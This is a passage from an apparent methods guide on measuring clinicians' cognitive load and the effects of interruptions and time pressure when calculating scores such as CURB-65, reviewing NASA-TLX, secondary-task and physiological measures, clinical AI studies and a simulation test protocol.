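| Temporal demand | How rushed the pace felt | 80 | 4 | 320 |
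| Performance | How well it went, from 0 (good) to 100 (poor) | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| Effort | How hard the doctor had to work to do that well | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged the doctor felt | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | | 290 | 15 | 920 |

The weights come from a separate step, in which the doctor looks at each of the 15 possible pairs of the six scales and picks the scale that contributed more to the load of the task. A scale's weight is the number of times the doctor picked it, from 0 to 5. According to NASA's manual, one set of weights can serve for several versions of a similar task, so a doctor who tries two CURB-65 forms needs to make the comparisons only once.

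The weighted score is the sum of the products divided by the sum of the weights:

920 / 15 = 61.3.

The raw score ignores the weights and is the plain average of the six ratings:

290 / 6 = 48.3.

The weighted score is higher because this doctor gave the largest weights to the two scales with the highest ratings. The low rating for physical demand has no effect on the weighted score but has a sixth of the weight in the raw one.

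Many researchers now skip the weights. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) attributes this to the time weighting takes and to studies that found weighted and raw scores to be highly correlated. *The Impact of Electronic Health Records on Family Physicians* also used raw scores, to keep the questionnaire short. Across 29 studies that compared the two methods, Hart found that the raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, and concluded that "it seems you can take your pick". Babaei and colleagues criticise the weights because no scale can receive more than a third of the total weight, however much it dominates the task, and because anyone who answers consistently gives one scale a weight of zero. For a clinical score, the raw version is the sensible default, since weighting has no clear benefit.

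Scores from different versions of the NASA-TLX are not comparable. Some researchers drop the physical demand scale for desk work, which would give 280 / 5 = 56 in this example. The same answers can produce a score of 48, 56 or 61 depending on the version, so readers cannot interpret a score reported only as "a NASA-TLX of 56".

The performance scale causes another problem, because its low end means good. NASA's instructions warn that this order has confused people. If the doctor in the example thought high meant good and marked 70 instead of 30, the raw score would rise from 48.3 to 55. That change is about as large as the effects reported in studies of new software, so it's worth checking any form on which a user who made no mistakes rates their performance as poor.

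### Why no score counts as too high

Hart thinks a useful workload "redline", a cut-off score (say, 60) above which a procedure is too demanding to use, is a long way off. People rate a task partly relative to what they did just before it, and some never use the ends of the scale.

Published averages give a rough idea of what is usual. Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 556 papers in which the average score was 42, and another in which scores ran from 6 to 89. In two samples from the second review, people who were only waiting scored 12 and 15. A score of 61 is therefore above average, but it doesn't show that the doctor is overloaded. *High-Fidelity Simulation to Assess Task Load Index and Performance* reports a median of 61 for 53 anaesthesia and intensive care residents across ten simulated scenarios, which the researchers considered valuable for training. Equal steps on the scale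 may not reflect equal changes in load, so a score of 80 doesn't necessarily mean a third more load than 60.

Even comparisons can fail to show which of two versions is harder if different people rate each one. Babaei and colleagues had 98 people type sentences with a single key while groups of letters lit up in turn. Each group stayed lit for one second in the easy version and half a second in the hard one. People using the hard version let about twice as many groups go by for each character they typed, yet their average raw workload score was 48, compared with 52 for the easy version, a difference that was not statistically significant.

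Babaei and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire may not be sensitive enough for such tasks. Another possible explanation is that the two groups typed at almost the same speed. On average, a character took about 5.6 seconds in the easy version (5.64 steps of one second) and about 5.9 seconds in the hard one (11.81 steps of half a second). People using the hard version may not have felt that it was harder, particularly as nobody tried both. An evaluator comparing two clinical scores should have every participant use both, with half starting on each.

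### What clinicians' ratings respond to

Among the studies covered here, the largest set of clinician ratings comes from anaesthesia. *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* (Said, Gozdzik and colleagues, 2020) pooled 1,160 questionnaires from four computer-based studies of about 130 doctors and nurses in Switzerland and Germany. Participants looked at patients' vital signs or blood-clotting results, then described or diagnosed the patient's condition. The team left out the physical demand scale.

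If the questionnaire measures load, scores should rise when a task gets harder and fall with experience, and they mostly did. Scores were higher when participants had to do simple sums at the same time, and lower when they got the task right. Senior doctors scored 8.0 points lower than residents. Nurse anaesthetists scored about the same as residents. The team had not predicted this result, which it attributes to the nurses' experience. Men and women gave similar ratings.

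Some of the differences in scores were unrelated to the task's difficulty. Scores were 5.9 points lower in the second half of a session than in the first, presumably because of practice. Participants in Frankfurt scored 8.0 points lower than those in Zurich, perhaps because the Frankfurt doctors were more experienced. A hospital that tried a new form after the old one, or compared its own staff with another hospital's, could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the form.

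Said and colleagues found the largest effect with two displays they had invented, which turn the readings into an animated patient or blood clot. Ratings averaged 40.2 with these displays and 54.6 with conventional ones. The team patented both displays and was developing one with a manufacturer, so someone else should repeat the comparison. They say that a true validation would check the ratings against physical signs of stress. The participants also had no other duties during the tests, unlike a doctor working out CURB-65 on a night shift.

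### Giving users a second task

Questionnaires depend on clinicians noticing their own cognitive load, and a clinician who is struggling to keep up may have no attention left to notice it. The secondary-task method avoids this problem by having the clinician respond to an occasional signal while carrying out the procedure. If the procedure takes most of the clinician's attention, responses to the signal slow down or stop.

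The detection response task is one way to measure cognitive load. In *Design and validation of a simulated multitasking environment*, a study of the load on infantry squad leaders, participants pressed a button attached to the index finger whenever a device on their forearm vibrated. The researchers recorded each person's reaction time and the share of signals they detected, counting only responses between 0.1 and 2.5 seconds after the signal. They chose vibration because it interferes less with looking and listening than a light or a sound would. The same reasoning applies to a doctor who has to read a chart and listen to a patient.

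In a hypothetical example, doctors respond to a signal in 0.4 seconds on average when they are doing nothing else. While scoring patients, they take 0.5 seconds with one form and 0.9 seconds with another, and they miss a fifth of the signals with the second form. If they make scoring errors at the same rate with both forms, the first form leaves them more spare attention.

Two studies show what the method can detect in clinical work. In *The effect of multitasking on the communication skill and clinical skills*, medical students who had not yet formally qualified to take blood responded significantly more slowly while doing so, and some delays were long enough to suggest overload. *Influence of Mental Workload on the Performance of Anesthesiologists* describes earlier research in real operations, in which novices took longer than experienced colleagues to respond to a vibrating phone. In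 its own simulator experiment, a simple second task did not significantly affect how well either novices or experts put a healthy patient to sleep. Performance on the main task can therefore look normal while people differ in how much attention they have left.

The method has limits. When the medical students had to listen to something while taking blood, their responses did not slow any further. Perhaps they had stopped listening, in which case the test would have missed the effect it was meant to detect. A slow response also doesn't show whether the user was thinking hard, holding something or ignoring the signal. Esmaeili Bijarsari (2021) points out in *A Current View on Dual-Task Paradigms and Their Limitations* that there is no standard procedure, so reaction times from different studies are hard to compare.

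*Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing*, a recent review, describes another way to use a second task. The evaluator deliberately makes it demanding and watches whether performance on the main task gets worse. The evaluator has to tell users beforehand which task to prioritize, because the load will show up in the other one, either as worse signal responses or as wrong totals.

### Pupils and heartbeats

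Physiological measures of cognitive load can be taken without asking the user questions. According to *Cognitive Ergonomics*, a review of ways to reduce load in outpatient clinics, pupils widen and rapid eye movements slow down as load increases. But pupils also react to light. If an evaluator compares a paper card with a bright screen in a dim ward, a difference in pupil size could be due to the screen's brightness rather than cognitive load.

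Heart rate alone is a poor measure of mental effort because fear and physical work, such as chest compressions, also raise it. In *Using Task-Evoked Pupillary Response to Predict Clinical Performance during a Simulation Training*, participants' heart rates rose significantly after a simulated cardiac arrest, and those with the highest rates did worse. The paper attributes the rise to the body's stress response.

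Heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between beats, is a popular alternative. In *Heart Rate and Heart Rate Variability Correlate with Clinical Reasoning Performance*, Solhjoo, Haigney and colleagues (2019) fitted medical students with portable heart monitors, showed them three filmed consultations and asked for a diagnosis and a plan. The students who rated the cases as more complex had more variable heartbeats, with a correlation of 0.71 for the most common measure of variability. Researchers tend to expect variability to fall as load rises, because mental stress usually goes with lower activity in the nerves that calm the heart. To explain the result, the team suggests that stress raised the students' blood pressure, which triggered a reflex that calms the heart.

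That may be right, but nobody measured blood pressure, and the analysis included only ten students. The team also tested many combinations of heart measures, cases and stages of the task, so some correlations would have looked significant by chance. If an increase and a decrease in variability can both count as signs of load, an evaluator can't use either to choose between two forms.

Measuring variability also has practical problems. Solhjoo and colleagues had to discard the data of five of their 15 students because of noise, missing time stamps or incomplete recordings. They also calculated variability over stretches of four and a half minutes, so a doctor who has three minutes to work out CURB-65 would finish before the first stretch ended.

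### Load in studies of clinical AI

Developers of clinical AI often promise to reduce cognitive load, and some now measure it. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tests AICare, a tool that predicts risks for kidney and obstetric patients. AICare shows how a patient's risk has changed over time and which findings matter most, and a language model writes a short summary.

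Sixteen clinicians, 13 in nephrology and three in obstetrics, each assessed ten real, anonymised patients in a quiet office. Nephrology staff judged the risk that a dialysis patient would die within a year, and obstetricians judged the risk of premature birth. Each clinician assessed five patients with AICare and five with a plain digital summary of the same records. Nine started with AICare and seven with the summary. All 16 filled in the six NASA-TLX scales after each set of five patients, and the researchers used the raw score.

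| Measure | With AICare | Without | Clinicians in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw NASA-TLX | 41.6 | 47.5 | 16 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.71 | 3.29 | 16 |
| Seconds per patient | 118 | 113 | 12 |
| Correct assessments | 72.5% | 62.5% | 8 |

The differences in load and confidence were statistically significant, but those in time and accuracy were not. With eight clinicians and five patients each, 29 of 40 assessments were correct with AICare and 25 of 40 without it. That is too few assessments to show whether the tool improves accuracy.

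Load fell by 5.9 points, which is as large as the practice effect that Said and colleagues found within a single session. Zhu and colleagues reduced the influence of practice by varying the order. The tool seems to have helped junior and senior clinicians about equally, since the average fall was 5.8 points for juniors and 6.0 for seniors. Zhu and colleagues describe the fall as particularly pronounced among juniors because only that group's result was significant.

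The juniors also reported lower load while performing worse. Their load fell from 51.5 to 45.7 and their confidence rose from 3.00 to 3.69, but their accuracy fell from 73% to 60%. Someone who looked only at the questionnaires would conclude that the tool was a success for juniors. However, the accuracy figures cover only three of the seven juniors, and a fall from 11 to nine correct answers out of 15 could easily be chance. It is also doubtful that all three were juniors. Zhu and colleagues define juniors as having up to five years' experience, but only one of the eight clinicians in the accuracy comparison had so little. The numbers add up only if the other two counted as juniors were nurses with 11 to 15 years' experience.

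Still, the screen recordings suggest how such a pattern could arise. The same three people inspected points on the risk chart 0.6 times on average, compared with 2.1 for the seniors. Checking an AI's reasoning takes effort, so a user who skips it will feel less load. Zhu and colleagues warn of automation bias among juniors. A lower load score can therefore mean either that the tool has removed pointless searching or that the user has stopped checking.

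People can also take longer on a task without rating its load much higher. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 members of the public to estimate whether strangers earned more than the median income. Those who worked alone took 41 seconds per estimate, and those who saw an AI's recommendation with the evidence for and against it took 57. Their average load ratings were almost the same, at 26 and 27 out of 100. Participants made only four estimates and rated their load once at the end, so the extra 16 seconds per estimate may have been too little to affect their ratings, though clinicians who use a score 20 times a shift might notice the added time.

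### Which measure to use

*Enhancing Cognitive Ergonomics in Robotic Surgery*, a recent review, describes an ideal measure of load as continuous, non-invasive, sensitive, specific and usable in realistic conditions. No existing measure meets all of these criteria, so some researchers combine several. *The impact of intraoperative optical coherence tomography on cognitive load*, a study of simulated eye surgery, combined the raw NASA-TLX with time, precision, and eye and heart recordings. Using this many measures makes sense for a long operation, but most tests of a bedside score need fewer.

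For a comparison of two forms or two scores, the raw NASA-TLX is usually enough, alongside a count of errors and the time taken. It requires very few resources, and clinicians' ratings change with distraction and experience. The same people should use both versions, with half starting on each, and rate each version straight after using it. The evaluator should publish all six ratings as well as the average, because problems in different ratings may need different remedies. High temporal demand may mean that clinicians need more time or fewer items, while high frustration may come from a slow login.

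Clinicians on a busy ward may not be able to stop to fill in a questionnaire. NASA's manual describes simulator studies in which people rated their load later, while watching a replay of the task, and gave much the same answers as they had during it. An evaluator could do this with a recording of a simulated shift. With real patients, filming raises consent problems, so a short questionnaire at the next quiet moment is more realistic.

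A secondary task, such as responding to a signal, is worth adding when the evaluator needs to know how much attention a procedure leaves free, for example because the nurse who calculates the score must also watch the patient. It can also show which step causes the load, because a delayed response occurs at a particular moment, whereas a single rating covers the whole task. The secondary task should be used in simulation, because distracting a nurse with a signal could harm a real patient. Participants should also score some cases without the signal so that the evaluator can see whether it causes mistakes.

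Physiological measures suit long procedures during which users can't answer questions. *A scoping review of cognitive load assessment tools suitable for clinicians* recommends measuring heart-rate variability during an emergency procedure to control bleeding and using an adapted NASA-TLX afterwards, but says this combination still needs validation in clinical settings. Recordings made during a score that takes a few minutes are too short and ambiguous to justify the equipment. Pupil size may be useful in a laboratory where the lighting and screens stay the same.

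Whatever the measure, evaluators should use cognitive load to choose between two procedures only when clinicians carry them out about equally well. If a new form lowers the load score by ten points but doubles the number of missed alerts, the evaluator should reject it.

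## Testing under time pressure and interruption

A doctor who scores patients easily in a quiet room may make mistakes when a phone rings halfway through. An interruption is an outside event, such as a call, a colleague's question or a software alert, that makes a person leave one task for another. Multitasking is doing two tasks at once, such as adding up points while answering a question. The rate of interruptions depends heavily on the place. In *Why is it so difficult to measure the effects of interruptions*, Magrabi, Li and colleagues cite rates from one every two hours to 23 an hour in emergency, intensive care and surgery.

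An evaluator can use such a rate to estimate how many scores an interruption will hit. Westbrook, Raban and colleagues (2018), in *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions, multitasking, fatigue*, counted 7.9 interruptions an hour among emergency doctors in Sydney. If interruptions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one during a three-minute score is

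1 − e^(−7.9 × 3/60) ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three. For a score that takes one minute, it is 12%. A quick score therefore has an advantage on a busy ward that a test in a quiet room would miss.

### What happens to a half-added score

Psychologists usually explain the harm from interruptions with the memory-for-goals account, which *Opportune moments for task interruptions* summarises. In this account, a goal is a mental representation of an intention to do something. Goals compete, and the most active one determines what the person does next. A goal's activation fades with time, so people take longer to resume a task and make more errors in it after a long interruption than after a short one.

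A later addition to the account covers how people find their place after an interruption. They remember the steps they have just completed, the latest one most strongly, and they know the order of the steps from long-term memory. To resume, a doctor has to combine the two, for example by remembering that breathing rate was the last thing measured and knowing that blood pressure comes next. If the memory of the last step has faded, the doctor may skip a step or repeat one.

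The acronym CURB-65 may not protect doctors from losing their place when they are interrupted. *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning* tested an acronym for a fixed sequence of steps unrelated to pneumonia. The rate of sequence errors was 22% after long interruptions and 7% after short ones, and having the acronym made no significant difference. An acronym can help a doctor recall the steps, but not which one they had reached. The running total is even more vulnerable to interruption because nothing in long-term memory helps to reconstruct it. A doctor who loses it has to score the items again.

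The damage depends on when the interruption comes. Take the invented woman of 65 with pneumonia, who scores one point each for breathing rate, blood pressure and age, and whose correct total is 3. Her doctor is working out the score mentally:

| When the phone rings | What the doctor has to remember | A possible mistake | Total recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first item | The intention to score the patient | Never starts | None |
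| After the breathing rate | The place reached and a running total of 1 | Restarts at age and skips blood pressure | 2 |
| After the breathing rate | The same | Counts the breathing rate twice | 4 |
| Halfway through the blood pressure of 124/60 | The place, the running total and which figure is still to check | Remembers that the systolic figure was normal and moves on | 2 |
| After reaching 3, before writing it down | The total, and that it calls for action | Feels finished and goes to the next patient | None |

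Four of the five mistakes lead to a missed alert. The other, counting an item twice, does no harm here but would cause a false alert in a patient whose correct total is 2. The mistake in the last row is a post-completion error, in which someone achieves the main goal but forgets a small remaining step. Magrabi and colleagues describe a nurse who gives a drug and then fails to record it.

*A systematic review of the psychological literature on interruption*, by Li, Magrabi and Coiera, covered 63 experiments, mostly from outside health care. Interruptions during a task consistently did more harm than interruptions between tasks, and the harm was usually greater when people were holding a lot in mind. Interruptions that resembled the main task also tended to be worse, because people confuse similar material when they return to the task. If a clinician is partway through adding up a CURB-65 score,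 a question about another patient's blood pressure is therefore probably more harmful than a question about the rota.

*An experimental study on the impact of clinical interruptions* (Jones, Wilkins and colleagues, 2017) reports similar results from a simulation in which 26 residents (doctors in specialist training) put a tube into a large vein of a mannequin. Fifteen were interrupted while using ultrasound to find the vein, and 11 while cleaning the skin. Performance scores fell over the procedure in the first group and rose in the second. The first group also took a median of 148 seconds to get into the vein, compared with 44 seconds in the second, though some of that time may have been the interruption itself.

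The theory is less settled than the practical findings. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* examines whether people lose a suspended goal because it decays or because they actively suppress it to work on the new task. In *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions*, people with more working memory capacity were more accurate after an interruption but no quicker to restart, although the memory-for-goals account predicts both. An evaluator does not need to resolve this dispute, since both explanations predict difficulty when people resume the interrupted task.

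### Timing the interruption

Li and colleagues define two delays. The interruption lag is the time between noticing an interruption and leaving the main task to deal with it. The resumption lag is the time between the end of the interruption and restarting the main task. The interruption lag can be useful, because a doctor who says "one moment" can rehearse the running total or write it down.

Suppose a doctor takes 150 seconds from starting a score to writing the total. During that time a phone rings, she takes 4 seconds to answer, talks for 60 seconds, and needs 7 seconds to find her place afterwards. Following Magrabi and colleagues' formula, her time on the task itself is

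150 − 60 − 4 − 7 = 79 seconds.

If she normally takes 90 seconds, she has sped up, perhaps to make up for the call. Li and colleagues found that interrupted people sometimes finish faster, but with more stress and a higher perceived workload. Total time alone would not show this.

Resumption lag is very sensitive and easy to measure from a screen recording, but it's only an indirect measure of safety. A doctor who restarts after two seconds may remember exactly where she was, or she may have skipped a check that a more careful colleague would spend ten seconds on.

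### Interrupted prescribing in a Sydney emergency department

Westbrook and colleagues' study is among the few to link interruptions to errors in real clinical work. In 2014, two observers shadowed 36 emergency doctors at a 440-bed teaching hospital for 120 hours, all on weekday day shifts. They recorded each task, interruption and period of multitasking on handheld computers. The doctors knew that the study concerned work patterns. While observed, 28 of them wrote a total of 239 medication orders on paper charts, and a pharmacist who had not seen the observers' records checked the orders for errors.

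The pharmacist found 208 errors. Of these, 27 were clinical, such as a wrong drug or dose, and 181 were legal or procedural, such as an unapproved abbreviation or a missing frequency. Doctors were interrupted more often while prescribing, at 9.4 times an hour, and multitasked for 20% of their prescribing time, compared with 5% of their time overall.

The team also measured each doctor's working memory capacity with a computer test that alternates sums with letters to remember, which is not unlike adding up a score while keeping a patient's results in mind. The rate ratios below show how many times as many errors per order doctors made when each factor applied, after adjustment for the others in the model, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

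| Factor | Clinical errors | Procedural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption while prescribing | 2.82 (1.23 to 6.49) | 1.08 (0.77 to 1.51) |
| Multitasking while prescribing | 1.91 (0.79 to 4.65) | 1.86 (1.35 to 2.56) |
| Ten more points (out of 75) on the memory test | 0.81 (0.71 to 0.92) | 0.81 (0.76 to 0.87) |
| Less sleep than usual the night before | 16.44 (4.84 to 55.81) | 1.33 (0.76 to 2.30) |

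Westbrook and colleagues found that doctors made clinical errors nearly three times as often when they were interrupted, while the rate of procedural errors hardly changed. They suggest this is because choosing the right drug takes thought, whereas writing the correct abbreviation is almost automatic. If the same is true of clinical scores, interruptions should cause more errors on the confusion item in CURB-65 than on the age item.

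The table doesn't support their further remark that multitasking was linked to procedural errors but not to clinical ones. The ratios are almost identical, at 1.86 for procedural errors and 1.91 for clinical errors, and the second fails to reach statistical significance only because there were so few clinical errors.

The scarcity of clinical errors also weakens the main result, because the model for these errors estimates ten coefficients from only 27 of them. When errors are rare, the number of errors limits what a model can estimate, so having at least ten prescribing tasks per variable does not justify the model's size, as the team argues it does. The ratio comparing the most junior doctors with consultants is 56, with an interval from 4 to 761, and the striking figure for sleep comes from the 11 sessions after which doctors reported sleeping less than usual. The figure of 2.82 for interruptions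 is compatible with either a small increase or a sixfold one.

An observational study also cannot show that the interruptions caused the errors. A complicated order takes longer to write, which leaves more time for interruptions, and there are more ways to get it wrong. The model adjusts for the patient's age and several facts about the doctor, but not for the difficulty of each order. All the data come from one hospital, and the pharmacist judged 94% of the errors insignificant or minor.

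### Tasks that nobody finishes

Li and colleagues cite an emergency department study in which doctors failed to return to 19% of interrupted tasks. Abandoning a score such as CURB-65 partway through may be worse than getting the total wrong, because it leaves the same blank in the notes as forgetting the score altogether.

Not returning to some of the 19% was probably harmless, because a colleague took over or the patient no longer needed the task done. Doctors may also have returned to some tasks after the observers had left. Still, the figure fits the memory-for-goals account, in which people resume an unfinished task only when its goal becomes more active in memory than the goal that replaced it.

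Doctors who do return to an interrupted task may hurry through it. *The Effects of Interruptions on Oncologists' Patient Assessment and Medication Ordering Practices* (Trbovich, Griffin and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier study by Westbrook's group, which found that interrupted tasks took less time than uninterrupted ones after correcting for the fact that longer tasks are interrupted more often. An evaluator who compares average times on a ward without this correction could reach the opposite conclusion.

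### Interruptions in the laboratory

Experiments can show whether interruptions cause errors or delays, because the researcher decides who is interrupted and when. Magrabi, Li and colleagues (2010) gave 32 hospital doctors four prescribing tasks, some simple and some complex, on an electronic ordering system in a computer laboratory, and interrupted them during half of the tasks. The team found no effect of interruptions on errors or completion time. Complex tasks took significantly longer to complete than simple ones, and doctors took an average of 9.6 seconds to resume them after an interruption, compared with 3.4 seconds for simple tasks.

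This doesn't show that interruptions are harmless. Error rates ran from 0.5% (one wrong drug in 192 selections) to 16% (five failures to enter an allergy in 32 chances), so there were few errors to compare. In their methods paper, Magrabi and colleagues say that detecting a small effect takes 156 participants, a fairly small one 71, and a medium one 27. Those numbers match a one-sided test, which can detect only harm. The more usual two-sided test needs about 199, 90 and 34, so an experiment with 32 doctors could easily have missed anything below a medium effect.

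*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* also reports detecting no effect of interruptions on errors. It offers the sensible explanation that participants had plenty of time to recall their next action and could see their half-completed orders on the screen.

In experiments on diagnosis, interruptions have also mostly slowed clinicians without causing more mistakes. In *Disrupting diagnostic reasoning*, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015) had 152 residents and 46 emergency physicians diagnose 20 written cases. Interruptions added about eight seconds to the response time and did not change accuracy.

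*Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* (Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments that looked for an effect, each under harsher conditions than the last. In the first, 20 residents were interrupted in every other case. In those cases, they read the case for 15 seconds, did a word puzzle, and then saw the whole case again. Their accuracy was 0.88 out of 2, compared with 0.91 for the 22 residents who were not interrupted.

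The second experiment, with 78 residents, replaced the puzzles with realistic requests, such as an intern asking for advice about another patient. The request came between the history and the test results of the case being diagnosed, and no resident could turn back to the history. Accuracy was again almost the same (0.95 and 0.94). Interrupted residents spent 699 seconds on each case instead of 505, but the longer time may include writing their replies.

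In the third experiment, 30 residents also saw messages that they were falling behind. This time the interrupted group scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. Alajaji and colleagues concede that reading a request on a screen lacks the emotional stress of a real department. They also noticed that the residents in the second experiment were in the middle of their exams and may have taken the task unusually seriously.

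Other simulations have had different results. In *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration*, Prakash, Koczmara and colleagues (2014) planted errors in simulated chemotherapy tasks and interrupted each nurse at the same points. Westbrook and colleagues report that interruptions were associated with more errors in that experiment. They also describe a simulated operation in which every anaesthetist who responded immediately to an interruption then failed to check a blood product before transfusing it.

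### Why wards and laboratories disagree

The conflict is partly statistical, because a modest real effect is compatible with both results. The lower end of Westbrook and colleagues' interval is 1.23, and an experiment with 32 doctors would not detect a 23% increase in rare errors.

The tasks also differ. Magrabi and colleagues mostly recorded slips in using the software, such as picking the wrong item from a list, whereas the Sydney pharmacist's clinical errors included drugs that were wrong for the patient's other illnesses. A half-written order on a screen or on paper reminds the doctor to finish it, but not to check the patient's kidney function first.

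Laboratory interruptions also end on schedule, and participants can then resume the original task. In an emergency department, a call about one patient can lead to ten minutes with another in a different room while a third gets worse. Almost everyone in an experiment returns to the interrupted task, so experiments miss what may be the most common harm, failing to return to it. The field study probably overestimates the effect of interruptions if difficult orders attract more of them.

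Neither set of results applies directly to clinical scores. A paper form with a box for each item resembles the electronic orders because it shows which items are done. A doctor who works out a score mentally has no such record, and the experiment on acronyms suggests that people without one lose their place quite often.

### What time pressure does to accuracy

Most controlled experiments on time pressure also concern diagnosis. In *Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?* (2016), Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues randomly divided 42 senior residents at three Saudi hospitals into two groups, and each resident diagnosed eight written cases. After every case, the 23 residents in one group were told that they were behind schedule. They spent 96 seconds on a case and had an accuracy of 0.33, compared with 152 seconds and 0.51 for the other 19. If these scores are shares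 of correct answers, the error rate was 67% under time pressure and 49% without it, a relative difference of just over a third.

In a follow-up study, *Factors underlying suboptimal diagnostic performance in physicians under time pressure* (ALQahtani, Rotgans and Mamede, 2018), residents under time pressure again did worse. They also reported more stress and thought of fewer possible diagnoses, which may explain why they did worse.

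Monteiro and colleagues, by contrast, found no loss of accuracy when they told some participants to work fast and others to work slowly. But the fast group took only a quarter less time per case than the slow group (55 seconds against 73), while the Saudi residents cut their time by more than a third. Being told to hurry is also less stressful than hearing after every case that one has fallen behind. Experience may matter too, as the emergency physicians were quicker than the residents and far more accurate (71% against 43%). A later analysis by Alqahtani and colleagues suggested that pressure harms accuracy only when the cases are not too difficult and the doctors have intermediate expertise. They looked for that pattern after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new data.

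In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, Monick and Zhang (2025) had 39 emergency doctors read about a patient with signs of a blood clot in the lung, some under a strict deadline with a 62-second countdown on the screen. The deadline had no significant effect on whether doctors listed the clot among their top three diagnoses (P = 0.09), though with so few doctors the study could have missed a sizeable effect. Among doctors who listed the clot, those under the deadline were more likely to put it first.

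*How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 109 people, mostly final-year medical students, answered 16 clinical questions using a literature search tool, with a limit of three, six or nine minutes. The researchers assigned the limits at random but classified time pressure by participants' own ratings of whether they had enough time. By that measure, participants got 41% right under high time pressure and 65% under low. Harder questions feel more rushed and are more often answered wrongly at any time limit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time.

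Time pressure can also change how people use an aid. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a cut-off for one kind of genetic test.

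In about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side after seeing wrong advice. The time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate and led experts to rely more on the AI. The AI improved performance overall, and time pressure harmed assisted work less than unaided work. But everyone worked alone first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. An evaluator comparing a score with and without a calculator should therefore set the same deadline for both versions and vary their order.

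These results on diagnosis are hard to apply to scoring. A hurried diagnostician considers fewer possibilities, whereas a hurried user of CURB-65 has a fixed list to get through and is more likely to save time by skipping the ten-question mental test or copying an estimated breathing rate from the chart. HEART's error multiplier of up to 11 for a shortage of time can't be used to estimate the effect either, because in a task like the Saudi residents', half the answers were already wrong and the error rate can't rise elevenfold.

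### A test protocol for a score

Most of the evidence on interruptions and clinical errors comes from prescribing and giving drugs, and most of the evidence on deadlines comes from diagnosis. None of these studies interrupted clinicians while they calculated a clinical score. The closest is Trbovich and colleagues' study of seven cancer specialists, whose ordering work included calculating body surface area and kidney function. The specialists were interrupted about eight times an hour and usually dealt with interruptions immediately or while continuing to work. However, the study did not set out to count calculation errors. An evaluator who wants to know how interruptions affect the calculation of a score will have to test it.

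Deliberate interruptions, like a secondary task, belong in simulation. The first step is to set a realistic deadline. Monick and Zhang timed 11 doctors in a pilot before choosing theirs, and van der Vegt and colleagues based their limits on the average time in an earlier study, plus and minus about one standard deviation. Both methods measure how long people take, but for a bedside score it is better to watch the ward and find out how much time people have. If doctors get three minutes, the test should allow three minutes, including the time to find the inputs where the ward keeps them. Some patients should be assessed without a deadline, so that the evaluator can separate mistakes caused by haste from mistakes caused by the form.

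The interruptions should come at steps fixed in advance. For CURB-65, it is useful to interrupt after the third item, when the user has to remember their place and a running total, and again after the last addition but before they write down the result. The interruptions should resemble the ward's own in content and urgency, so a nurse asking about another patient's blood pressure is better than a puzzle. Williams (2023), in *Adapting interfaces to induce behaviour change*, found in simulated drug checks that urgent interruptions did more harm. Errors after an interruption also fell when the information was easier to reach, which is another reason not to give participants a tidy summary if the ward has none.

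Each participant should also score patients without interruption, as a control. The evaluator prepares two sets of patients whose correct total scores match, interrupts half the participants on the first set and the other half on the second, and varies which condition comes first. Practice and differences in difficulty then affect both conditions equally.

Participants also need another task, such as checking on a second patient or writing a prescription, and nobody should prompt them to go back to the score. Otherwise the test can't detect whether they abandon it. These requirements make the simulation longer and harder to run, but if the score reappears on the screen after each interruption, the test repeats the main weakness of the laboratory studies.

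For each patient, the evaluator records:

- whether the user finished the score, and the points and total they wrote
- whether the result was a missed or false alert
- which item the user did first after the interruption, to show skipped and repeated steps
- the interruption lag, the resumption lag and the remaining time on task
- any mistake that the user noticed and corrected

The last item matters because many slips never appear in the notes. In *Workflow interruption and nurses' mental workload in electronic health record tasks*, nurses could correct 68% of their errors themselves. If users make and correct many slips on a form, it may be safe in a calm simulation but unsafe when they have no time to check their entries.

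The number of scores needed depends mainly on how large an effect the evaluator wants to be able to detect. If p₀ is the share of wrong totals without interruption and p₁ the share with it, an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level requires roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

scores in each condition.

| Wrong totals without interruption | Wrong totals with interruption | Scores needed in each condition |
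|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% (close to the Sydney ratio for clinical errors) | about 70 |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 10% | 15% | about 680 |

The formula treats every score as independent. Comparing each doctor's scores with and without interruptions removes differences in general skill, but some doctors cope with interruptions much better than others. Having 40 doctors each score five patients in each condition is therefore safer than having ten doctors each score 20. Testing interruptions at two steps instead of one roughly doubles the number of interrupted scores needed, so most evaluators can test only one or two steps. Measuring the resumption lag requires far fewer participants, and a small pilot can use it to find the step where an interruption causes the longest delay.

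The results then have to be weighted by how often interruptions happen on the ward. Let q be the share of scores that an interruption hits, a the share of those that users abandon, and m₀ and m₁ the shares of due alerts that users miss in completed scores without and with interruption. If an abandoned score counts as no alert, the overall share of missed alerts is

m = (1 − q)m₀ + q[a + (1 − a)m₁].

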